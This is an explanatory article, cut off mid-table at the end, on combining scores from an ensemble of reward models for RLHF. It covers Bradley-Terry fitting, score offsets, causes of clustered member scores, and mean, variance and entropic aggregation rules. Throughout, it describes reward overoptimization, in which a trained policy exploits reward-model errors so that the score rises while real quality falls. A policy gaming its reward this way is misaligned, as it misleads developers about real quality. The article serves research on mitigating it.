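# Combining an ensemble of reward models into a single training score

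## Why are several reward models merged into one score, and what must be settled first?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how a human would judge the response. Language model developers use reward models because having people judge every response produced during training would cost too much. Every reward model makes mistakes, so developers often train several and have all of them score the same response. The group is called an ensemble, and each model in it is a member.

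Training still needs one number per response, so an aggregation rule combines the members' scores into one. The simplest rule takes the average. Others take the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty that grows with the spread of the scores. These rules give similar results when the members roughly agree, but they can give very different results when the scores fall into separate groups, for instance when eight members give a response a high score and two give it a very low one. The choice of rule then affects what the language model learns.

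### From comparisons to a trained policy

The data for a reward model usually consist of comparisons. A rater sees a prompt x with two responses and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a statistics paper of 1952, connects these choices to scores. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

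When two responses have the same score, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. A score gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring response, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 4 means 98%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compare this to Elo ratings in chess in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, since the difference between two players' Elo points predicts who wins. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the comparisons, where y⁺ is the response the rater chose and y⁻ is the other one.

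The next step trains the language model, which in this role bears the name "policy". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy and π₀ is the reference model, normally the same language model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference model, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible policy has a closed form:

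π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

The exponential explains why training favors responses that the reward model overrates. If the model overrates a response by 2 points, the error multiplies that response's weight by about 7 at β = 1 and by about 55 at β = 0.5. Small errors among good responses matter too. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, consider two responses that raters would prefer to a reference answer with probability 0.99 and 0.999. A person would hardly notice the difference, and a learned model probably cannot detect it reliably. Yet at β = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about ten.

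Selecting responses without any training has the same weakness. In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score, which favours responses that the reward model happens to overrate. Training the policy adds another problem, because the policy drifts toward kinds of text that were rare in the comparison data used to train the reward model.

The result is reward overoptimization, in which the learned score keeps rising past some point while real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. Its score, the gold reward, stood in for real quality. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimized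 policies against the smaller models. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants. This curve rises to a peak at d = a/(2b) and then declines.

Simple noise does not explain the decline. If a learned score were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on it would still raise the gold reward, though less efficiently. The KL penalty did not fix the problem either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted like stopping training early, and the gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

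The problem persists with newer models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters against a gold reward model of 70 billion, using best-of-n with n up to 8,192. In their theory, the achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the comparisons provide no more real information for further optimization to use. Their experiments, with M between 600 and 300,000, closely fit the predicted dependence on M. More data therefore helps, but slowly, which leaves room for methods that get more out of the same comparisons.

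### How developers build an ensemble

An ensemble is one such method. If the members err on different responses, a response that one member overrates will often get a low score from another. This works only for errors the members do not share.

Ensemble members are likely to differ somewhat. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of several tasks and model sizes. The largest models had similar accuracy on familiar data, reaching 71.4% on held-out comparisons of summaries with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two members built on different base models each chose the best of 16 sampled responses, they chose differently more than half the time.

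The easiest way to make the members differ is to change the random seed. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five members on the same data with the same settings. The seed changed only the starting values of the scoring layer (the head) and the order of the training examples. A developer can also vary the data, as Christiano and colleagues did by training each member on a different random resample of the comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five base models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times. This takes much more compute, but it produced more diverse members than changing the fine-tuning seed alone.

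Other designs share most of the network. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, describes ensembles of small heads on one frozen base model and ensembles of low-rank adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a large network. It also covers dropout, which switches off random units of one network at scoring time to produce a slightly different member each time. No method was consistently best. The starting model mattered a great deal, and small heads on a frozen base did much better when that base had already been trained as a reward model. The paper evaluates the uncertainty estimates but not policies trained on them.

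Ensemble members can depend on one another. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) adds members one at a time, all starting from the same checkpoint. Each new member fits the error left by the current ensemble and gets its own weight in the mixture, so counting every member as one equal vote would make little sense.

The main practical objection to ensembles is the compute they require. Coste and colleagues argue that fine-tuning several copies of an existing model takes little compute compared with pretraining a larger one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) objects that running several large models during online training takes too much compute to be practical, and proposes a single model that estimates its own uncertainty. Both claims can be true, since the first is about training an ensemble and the second is about running it on every response.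 Designs in which the reward models share a base model reduce the compute needed for both.

### Why the members need a common scale

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 3 to all of a member's scores on a prompt changes neither its predicted preferences nor its training loss. In general, r(x, y) + C(x) fits the comparisons exactly as well as r(x, y), for any function C of the prompt. Each member's scores therefore include an arbitrary offset for each prompt, and the comparison data does not make these offsets match across members.

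The offset does no harm with a single reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions differing only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy, and best-of-n picks the same response under both. Averaging is also safe, because the average of the members' offsets is constant for each prompt. The offsets become a problem under rules that use the minimum, the median or the spread of the members' scores.

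Suppose two members of an ensemble score two responses to the same prompt, P and Q. Member 1 gives them 1 and 0, and member 2 gives them 4 and 3. Both members predict that a rater would choose P with probability 73%, so they agree completely. But their scores differ by 3 points on each response, so a rule that penalizes spread would penalize both responses as if the members disagreed.

Now suppose that member 2 really does disagree and prefers Q.

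| Response | Member 1 | Member 2, no offset | Member 2, offset of +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Without the offset, the lowest score is −1 for P and 0 for Q, so a rule that takes the minimum picks Q. With the offset, member 1 gives the lower score both times, so P wins by 1 to 0, and the fact that member 2 scores P below Q has no effect. The offset also distorts the spread. Without it, the members' scores differ on P and match on Q. With it, the gap is 1 on P and 3 on Q, so a penalty on spread would fall hardest on Q. For this reason Eisenstein and colleagues call the median and the minimum "meaningless" when members have different offsets.

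The spread of scores can also differ between members. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher gold reward as the better one, however narrow the margin, which left the learned scores miscalibrated. A member with widely spread scores dominates the average, and its score is often the minimum too.

### Putting the scores on one scale

One remedy, used by Eisenstein and colleagues, is to add a small penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² during training. This pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero, which fixes the offset. *RewardUQ* uses the same term and calls it "a crucial practical step often overseen in practice", since differing offsets otherwise inflate the standard deviation across members. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", have no arbitrary offset and don't need this correction.

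After the reward models are trained, the developer can standardize each one's scores by subtracting that model's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. Christiano and colleagues normalized each model separately before averaging, and Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, recommend estimating the mean and standard deviation on data kept apart from training, search and final evaluation. But this removes only the part of a model's offset that is the same for every prompt. Afrin and Shihab write a standardized score as the sum of true quality, an offset that depends on the model and the prompt, and an error that depends on the response. They show that the remaining offsets and the errors each add a term to the expected disagreement between models, so a developer who treats all of the disagreement as uncertainty about the response is also counting the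 offsets.

Subtracting each member's score for a reference response to the same prompt corrects each prompt separately, because C(x) appears in both scores and cancels. A score of zero then means "as good as the reference". For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, where a canned reply would not work, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy and subtracted an estimate of the 85th percentile of their scores. If a member misjudges a single reference response, the error shifts all its scores for that prompt. Such errors affect a percentile of many samples less than the score of one canned reply.

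The remaining remedy, calibration on held-out data, learns a mapping from each member's raw scores to a common target. Isotonic calibration, for example, fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never decreases, which can correct a member that stretches only its high scores. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of merging scores from language models that act as judges, compared six aggregation rules on raw and calibrated scores. Calibration improved all six on one dataset of reviews, but on another, from Yelp, it worsened plain averaging and three other rules. Calibration should therefore be tested together with the rule that will use the scores. Even then, a mapping fitted across all prompts does not remove the offsets of individual prompts.

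### Ten members, four responses

This example assumes that the scores are on one scale, with each member's zero set at a reference answer to the same prompt. Ten members give invented scores to four candidate responses. Response A is based on an illustration in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), where eight of ten members assign a high reward and two flag the response as suspect.

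| Response | Scores of the ten members |
|---|---|
| A | +2, +2, +2, +2, +2, +2, +2, +2, −4, −4 |
| B | −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, +5.6, +5.6 |
| C | +3.2, +3.2, +3.2, +3.2, +3.2, −1.6, −1.6, −1.6, −1.6, −1.6 |
| D | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 |

Most of the reward models give response A a high score, but two score it far below the reference. Most give B a slightly negative score, while two score it very high. The models split evenly for and against C, and all give D the same middling score. If a training pipeline can keep only one of the four responses, which should it keep?

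## Why do the members' scores split into clusters?

The pipeline's choice among the four responses should depend on why the ten members gave the scores they did. Response A received eight scores of +2 and two of −4. If the two low scores reflect a defect that the other eight members miss, A is a bad response. If the scores reflect the tastes of different groups of people, A suits most of them but not all. The low scores might also come from members that give more weight to safety, and the high scores from members that give more weight to usefulness. Both sets of scores could then be accurate, and the developer would have to decide how to trade safety against usefulness.

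Differences in the members' score offsets can also produce clusters, so a split needs further explanation only if it remains after the developer has put the scores on one scale.

### Members that learned different stand-ins for quality

Reward models that rely on different features can fit the same comparison data. Suppose raters mostly chose responses that were both accurate and long. A model that tracks accuracy and a model that tracks length would fit those comparisons about equally well, and the random seed could determine which feature a member relies on. The members would agree on ordinary responses, because the longer response is usually the more accurate one. They would split over long responses full of errors, which become more common when a policy is trained.

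In this case at least one cluster of members is wrong about the response, and a fact check or more comparisons could show which. The average of the members' scores equals the expected quality if each member is equally likely to be right. But the size of a cluster is weak evidence that it is right, because members with the same base model and training data can easily share a mistake.

The evidence for this cause is mostly indirect. Eisenstein and colleagues found that members built on different base models often choose different responses. This is consistent with the cause, but ordinary random error could produce the same result.

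### People who disagree

Raters often disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) collects figures for three widely used datasets, in which raters agreed on 63 to 73% of comparisons.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example of why this matters. A company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions, and asks its users which responses they prefer. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

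When the clusters reflect different people's preferences, neither cluster is wrong. More data would allow a more precise estimate of the split but wouldn't remove it. Combining the scores then means deciding whose preferences count and by how much, which is a different problem from determining which members are accurate.

### How a single reward model merges its raters

This merging begins before there is any ensemble, because a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons already combines their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. The rater's income is hidden context in the Pell Grant example. They prove that ordinary preference learning then ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from a well-known voting rule. For a set of N responses,

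BC(a) = (1/N) · Σ_b p(a, b),

where p(a, b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b, and p(a, a) counts as one half. The Borda count is thus the average share of raters who prefer a response to the others in the set.

The reason lies in the Bradley-Terry loss. At its minimum, the number of wins that the model predicts for each response equals the number in the data:

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b).

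The left side increases with r(a), so a response with more wins gets a higher score. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and the model can assign any score to any response.

The Borda ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility (the average benefit to the raters). Suppose a user asks how to pay for college. Response U explains a grant in detail, V gives general advice with one line about the grant, and W is a poorly written version of V. The grant matters a lot to 60% of the raters and not at all to the other 40%.

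| Response | Utility to the 60% | Utility to the 40% | Average utility | Borda count | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 5 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.57 | 1.24 |
| V | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.63 | 1.55 |
| W | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0 |

U has the highest average utility, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the other responses. But the reward model gives V the highest score because all raters prefer V to W. The model predicts that 58% of raters would prefer V to U, when 60% actually prefer U. If W had not been in the data, U would have scored higher than V. So the ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses the developer included in the comparisons.

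Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. They also show that the two rankings match if raters' departures from the average utility are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response, apart from some unusual distributions. Responses that divide people into camps can break this condition, since other responses to the same prompt may not divide them.

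No training method can fix this in general using comparisons alone, because comparisons record which response each rater prefers but not how strongly. If the grant were worth ten times as much to the 60%, they would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count in effect replaces each rater's utility for a response with its percentile among all responses, so very strong likes and dislikes tend to count for less than they would in an average of utilities. They note that this gives too little weight to the low-income students' preferences, but that a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

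Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. If the 60% claimed to prefer W to V, V's Borda count would fall to 0.43 and U would come first.

If every member trains on the same pooled comparisons, with enough data they all learn the same compromise. For example, if raters split evenly over 100 comparisons of the same two responses, members trained on random resamples of those comparisons would learn score gaps averaging about 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The members' scores would form one narrow peak between the two camps of raters. Disagreement among raters would produce clusters more directly if the developer trained different members on different groups' comparisons.

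### Attributes that pull apart

Sometimes the comparisons mix several criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public dataset, HH-RLHF, in which raters chose the more helpful and honest response in half the comparisons and the more harmless response in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves has no information about which criterion a rater used, so the criterion is hidden context.

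One experiment tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to produce harmful content. Each test paired a safe response with one that complied with the harmful request. The experiment also measured how often each model picked the more helpful response to harmless prompts.

| Comparisons used for training | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness | r² |
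|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful response more than half the time, since complying with a request is usually more "helpful" than refusing. The model trained on harmlessness almost never preferred it, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than guessing. The combined model's results fell between those of the other two.

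The last column comes from a variant of the reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response. The r² value is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses themselves, and the rest comes from hidden context. It was lowest for the combined data. A second variant, which predicts probabilities for a fixed set of scores, showed the same pattern, with values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

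If some members of an ensemble were trained for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, their scores would split on a response that complied with a harmful request, and both sets of scores could be correct. Merging the scores determines how much of one attribute makes up for a loss in the other. A developer who knows which criterion each comparison used can train separate models and choose this tradeoff deliberately. That is harder when raters interpret the same instructions differently, because nobody records which criterion each rater applied.

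The distinction between differing people and differing attributes is not sharp. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* that a usually timid driver may drive more aggressively when in a hurry. A dataset from that driver alone would contain two sets of preferences.

### How often human ratings form clusters

Wang, He and colleagues looked for clusters in two datasets where several people judged the same item. In HelpSteer2, raters score individual responses from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, ratings of the same response differed by at least 2 points in 43.49% of cases, and 28.20% of responses had separated clusters of ratings. For correctness, the figures were 41.99% and 27.79%.

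In MultiPref, raters compare two responses on a five-level scale from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. For overall preference, 45.64% of pairs had raters on opposite sides, and 37.23% had separated clusters. But only 11.40% counted as polarized, so many of the splits may be between raters who mildly prefer different responses. Agreement also depended heavily on the attribute being rated. On harmlessness, raters agreed completely in 87.11% of cases.

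Some of these clusters could be due to chance, because each item has only a handful of ratings. Suppose raters give a response a 2 half the time, and a 1 or a 3 a quarter of the time each. This distribution has one peak, but three raters still have a 9% chance of giving both a 1 and a 3 and no 2. The shares of items with separated clusters are therefore probably somewhat higher than the shares of items that really divide people.

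Wang, He and colleagues also tested their own reward model, which draws many sample scores for each response instead of giving a single number. They counted its output as multimodal if the samples fell into several separate regions of the rating scale. For helpfulness, the share of multimodal outputs increased with human disagreement:

| Human ratings of the response | Multimodal outputs |
|---|---|
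| At most 1 point apart | 37.6% |
| At least 2 points apart | 55.5% |
| Both low and high ratings | 63.2% |

Wang, He and colleagues take this as evidence that the model captures human disagreement, and the trend supports them. But the ratings in the first row are at most 1 point apart, so they cannot form separated clusters, and the model still produced several peaks for more than a third of these responses. Some of those peaks may reflect disagreement that a larger group of raters would have shown. Others are probably model errors, so a multimodal output is only a moderately reliable sign that people disagree about a response.

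Comparing whole distributions gave mixed results. The baseline predicted the same overall distribution for every response. For helpfulness, the model's samples were closer to the human ratings than the baseline was on all three distance measures. For correctness, the baseline was closer on two of the three.

### Why comparisons can hide the camps

Reward models usually learn from comparisons of two responses, which may not reveal opposing camps among raters. Suppose half of the raters rank three responses in the order U, V, W and the other half in the order W, V, U. Every pair then splits 50–50. Raters who chose at random would produce the same splits, so the dataset can't distinguish two firm camps from indifference unless it also links the choices made by each rater.

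Full rankings do distinguish two camps from coin tosses, because two camps produce only two of the six possible orders of U, V and W, while coin tosses produce all six. Myers and colleagues used this idea to teach robots from the preferences of several people. In one of their examples, a robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves, but the fruit shelf is full and users disagree about which of the other two is better.

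They model the raters as a mixture of M reward functions, each responsible for an unknown share of the rankings. Building on an earlier theorem, they show that rankings of K items are enough to identify the mixture, except in special cases, if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ! is the factorial. By this formula, rankings of six items are enough for two camps, and rankings of eight items are enough for six. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a particular model of how people rank things, in which they repeatedly pick a favorite from the items that remain, with some randomness. Shorter rankings may sometimes suffice, as in the example with three responses.

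### What measurements of ensembles show

The statistics on human raters do not show whether an ensemble's members form clusters. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) measured disagreement between ten reward models on the four parts of RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs where one response is known to be better. For each pair, it computed the variance across models of the better response's score and of the difference between the two responses' scores. Taking the difference removes any constant that a model adds to all its scores. Scores ran from 1 to 20.

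| Dataset | Variance of the score (median) | Variance of the difference (median) | Variance of the difference (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 | 2.37 |
| Chat, hard | 4.53 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The raw scores vary a lot, since a variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points. If a member's errors on the two responses were independent and equally large, the difference between its scores would have twice the variance of a single score. It has much less, particularly on reasoning, so most of the raw spread is common to both responses, as it would be if it came from offsets. Real disagreement remains on chat and safety. A minority of pairs account for much of it, since the means are well above the medians.

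The ten members were also less independent than ten separate models would be. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained one reward model based on Gemma-2B, a small open language model, then added nine more scoring heads and froze everything else. Each head is a single linear layer with 2,048 weights. They attribute the members' disagreement to limited data and the randomness of training.

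This design makes separate clusters unlikely. With the base model frozen, the Bradley-Terry loss is a convex function of a head's weights, so it has no separate local minima for different heads to reach. The heads differ because they start from different weights and train for only half a pass through the data. Members with separately pretrained base models can differ more in the proxies for quality they learn.

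Variance alone cannot show whether the members' scores form clusters. A variance of about 4 could come from ten scores spread smoothly around the mean, or from two tight groups of five members whose scores lie 4 points apart. Partly to keep the mathematics tractable, Banerjee and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, which has one peak. That assumption is not evidence that the ensemble's scores have only one peak.

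Testing whether an ordinary ensemble's scores have several peaks would require removing the offsets and then looking at the members' individual scores. Ten members are too few to show this for a single response, because even ten scores drawn from a flat distribution have a 47% chance of containing a gap between neighboring scores at least a quarter as wide as the whole distribution. A convincing test would need many more members, or a comparison of the gaps across thousands of responses with those expected by chance.

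### Three distributions that are easy to confuse

Penalizing the variance of an ensemble's scores often helps in practice, so one might infer that the scores usually have a single peak. This inference seems to conflict with Wang, He and colleagues' view that human preference is "inherently multimodal".

The inference is weak, because scores that form two distant clusters also have a high variance. A variance penalty lowers a response's score when the members disagree, whether or not their scores form clusters, and this helps whenever such responses tend to be worse than their average score suggests. Wang, He and colleagues themselves got slightly better selections by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, using a model whose sampled scores often had several peaks.

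Even if the scores of ordinary ensembles turned out to have a single peak, the two claims would not contradict each other, because they are about different distributions. One is about the scores that several reward models give to a response, and the other is about the judgments of several people. Members trained on pooled comparisons can agree on a compromise when people are divided, and they can split over a response that people would agree about. The samples from Wang, He and colleagues' model are one model's estimate of how human judgments vary, not the scores of separately trained members.

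A third distribution appears when one reward model scores many responses to the same prompt. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, report that these scores look like a mixture of normal distributions. On a math problem, for example, correct answers might score around one value and incorrect answers around another. Faria and Smith use this pattern to analyze best-of-n sampling and find, under strong assumptions, that how strongly it favors high scores depends on the number of samples in the mixture's dominant component and on their spread.

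| What varies | What stays the same | What two peaks would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The ensemble member | Prompt and response | The members learned different things |
| The person | Prompt and response | People want different things or apply different criteria |
| The response | Prompt and reward model | The policy produces better-scoring and worse-scoring kinds of response |

An aggregation rule merges the scores that different members give to the same response. The distribution of scores across responses can have several peaks even when all members agree on the score of every response, and in that case every rule that returns a unanimous score unchanged gives the same result.

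## What does a score built from the mean and the variance keep, and what does it lose?

Many aggregation rules use only the average of the members' scores and how widely they spread. If K members give a response the scores r₁, …, r_K, the mean and the variance are

μ = (1/K) · Σ rᵢ and σ² = (1/K) · Σ (rᵢ − μ)²,

and the standard deviation σ is the square root of the variance. The simplest rule returns μ. Two others subtract a penalty for disagreement, either λσ² or λσ, where λ is a positive number that the developer chooses. Coste and colleagues tested the variance penalty, μ − λσ², alongside the plain mean and the minimum. *RewardUQ* uses μ − λσ as a lower confidence bound, a value that the true reward should rarely fall below.

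The two penalties can rank responses differently. Suppose response X has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and response Y has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. With λ = 0.5, X scores 0.5 under either penalty, but Y scores 0 under the variance penalty and 1 under the standard-deviation penalty. The variance penalty also depends on the units. Doubling every score doubles the mean and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a developer who rescales the scores has to choose λ again.

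Neither penalty can separate responses whose scores have the same mean and variance. In the ten-member example, A has eight scores of +2 and two of −4, B has eight of −0.4 and two of +5.6, and C has five of +3.2 and five of −1.6. All three have a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 5.76, so any rule based only on these two numbers gives them the same score.

The value μ − 2σ, for instance, is −4 for all three. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 2% of them would fall below that value. In A, 20% of members score exactly −4, the largest share any distribution can have at or below μ − 2σ. In B, no member scores below −0.4.

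### Reasons to use only the mean and the variance

There is a theoretical argument for using the plain mean. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) bounds how much gold reward a developer loses by training on a learned reward instead. The bound is proportional to the learned reward's root-mean-square error on responses from the starting policy. If the members' errors are independent and average zero on every response, averaging K members divides that error by √K, so quadrupling K halves the bound. Under these assumptions, the mean is an unbiased estimate of real quality however the scores cluster. The paper lists the assumption of zero average error as a limitation, and errors shared by all members would violate it.

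Coste and colleagues object that the mean does not stop a policy from exploiting one faulty member. Suppose four of five members give a response the same score and the fifth overrates it by δ. The mean rises by 0.2δ, which has no upper limit. With a variance penalty of weight λ = 0.5, the merged score changes by 0.2δ − 0.08δ² instead. The policy can gain at most 0.125 points from this error, and it loses points once δ exceeds 2.5.

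Summarizing the ensemble's scores by their mean and variance loses nothing if the scores follow a normal distribution, because those two numbers determine the whole distribution. Any other summary, such as the 10th percentile, can then be calculated from them. Banerjee and colleagues, who assume normal errors, argue that this assumption can be a good approximation when extreme scores are rare.

These rules are also easy to compute because a program needs only the sum of the scores and the sum of their squares. The result changes smoothly with every member's score, whereas the minimum depends on only one member's score.

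### Deriving a pessimistic score from an adversary

Hahami and colleagues derive a penalty from an explicit assumption about how wrong the ensemble might be. They imagine an adversary who tries to minimize the expected reward by shifting the distribution of rewards, but who is itself penalized for doing so. For an ensemble, the adversary shifts the distribution by changing each member's weight.

Each member starts with a weight of 1/K. The adversary chooses new weights q₁, …, q_K and pays β times the KL divergence of the new weights from the equal ones. The adversary therefore minimizes

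Σ qᵢrᵢ + β · Σ qᵢ log(Kqᵢ), subject to Σ qᵢ = 1.

The first sum is the reweighted average score, and the second is the KL divergence. When β is small, moving weight onto the lowest-scoring members adds only a small penalty.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight equals the same constant c, which comes from the requirement that the weights sum to 1:

rᵢ + β · (log(Kqᵢ) + 1) = c.

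Solving for the weights gives

qᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/β) / (K · Z), where Z = (1/K) · Σ exp(−rⱼ/β).

It follows that log(Kqᵢ) = −rᵢ/β − log Z. Putting this into the cost term gives −Σ qᵢrᵢ − β log Z. Its first part cancels the reweighted average, which leaves the entropic score:

−β · log Z = −β · log( (1/K) · Σ exp(−rᵢ/β) ).

For response A at β = 1, the adversary puts 99% of the weight on the two members that gave −4. The average falls to −3.94, the penalty for reweighting is 1.54, and the total is −2.40. For B, the eight members with the lower score already hold 80% of the weight, so moving almost all of the rest to them adds a penalty of only 0.22. The average falls to −0.40, and the total is −0.18.

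The adversary can only reweight the members' scores, so the entropic score never falls below the lowest of them. It also never exceeds the mean, because the adversary can leave the weights equal without a penalty.

The same quantity is known in finance and economics as the entropic risk measure. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to expected utility theory. A person whose utility from a reward r is −exp(−r/β) would be indifferent between an uncertain reward and a guaranteed reward equal to the uncertain reward's entropic score. The paper also notes that the measure is not "coherent". A coherent risk measure has several properties, one of which is that doubling every reward doubles the result. Doubling A's scores at β = 1 changes its entropic score from −2.40 to −6.39, so β, like λ in the variance penalty, has to match the scale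 of the scores.

Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself imply that the score should be pessimistic. Hahami and colleagues also consider a Bayesian model in which a response with reward r succeeds with a probability proportional to exp(r/β). Averaging that probability over the members leads to the score β · log((1/K) · Σ exp(rᵢ/β)), which is never below the mean. At β = 1, A would get 1.78 and B would get 4.00. The reason to choose the adversary's version is that we expect the policy to find and exploit the reward models' errors.

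### How the entropic score relates to the other rules

As β grows, reweighting becomes too expensive for the adversary and the entropic score approaches the mean. As β shrinks toward zero, the score approaches the minimum. To see how, let m members share the lowest score, r_min. The entropic score then equals

r_min − β · log( (1/K) · Σ exp(−(rᵢ − r_min)/β) ).

If the other members' scores lie several multiples of β higher, their terms almost vanish and the sum is close to m. The result is then approximately

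r_min + β · log(K/m).

For A at β = 1, this gives −4 + log 5 = −2.39, close to the exact −2.40. At small β, the score thus depends on the position of the lowest cluster and the share of members in it, but hardly on the position of the higher cluster. If the eight members that scored A at +2 had scored it at +20, A's entropic score would have risen by only about 0.01.

When β is large compared with the gaps between scores, a different approximation works. Expanding the logarithm in powers of 1/β gives

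μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − κ₄/(24β³) + …

The coefficients are called cumulants. The first two are the mean and the variance. The third, κ₃, is the third central moment, the average of (rᵢ − μ)³. It is negative when a few members score far below the rest and positive when a few score far above. The fourth, κ₄, is the average of (rᵢ − μ)⁴ minus 3σ⁴.

Keeping only the first two terms of the entropic score's expansion gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For a normal distribution, all later cumulants are zero, so the variance penalty equals the entropic score exactly. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the three rules Coste and colleagues tested are all versions of the entropic score. The mean is its limit at large β, the minimum is its limit at small β, and the variance penalty is its two-term approximation.

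Adding a third term improves the approximation at large β but can make it much worse at small β. At β = 1, the three-term score is −5.54 for A, which is below the lowest score from any ensemble member, and 1.38 for B, which is above B's mean. For these two responses, the series converges only when β is greater than about 1.75. A developer who has the individual scores can use the exact formula instead, which needs only a sum of exponentials.

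### Two settings that share a symbol

The KL penalty in policy training also has a coefficient called β, and Hahami and colleagues give both parameters the same value for simplicity. The formula λ = 1/(2β) then fixes the variance penalty, so the developer has nothing extra to tune. They add that the two values need not be equal, since the KL coefficient limits how far the policy can move and the other β sets how much to distrust the ensemble.

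The pessimism parameter β and the KL penalty can differ greatly in practice. Coste and colleagues trained policies with a KL penalty of 0.01 and λ = 0.1, which corresponds to β = 5. If β had equaled the KL penalty, λ would have been 50, or 500 times as large.

Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for poorly calibrated variances. For example, if the ensemble's variance is ten times too large, a λ ten times smaller cancels the error. Setting λ by formula removes that correction, so the variance has to be accurate.

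### The four responses under both scores

The table compares the variance penalty, with λ = 1/(2β), and the entropic score. Here β refers only to pessimism about the ensemble.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 5.76 | 5.76 | 5.76 | 0 |
| Third central moment | −20.736 | +20.736 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest member | −4 | −0.4 | −1.6 | 0.5 |
| Variance penalty, β = 1 | −2.08 | −2.08 | −2.08 | 0.5 |
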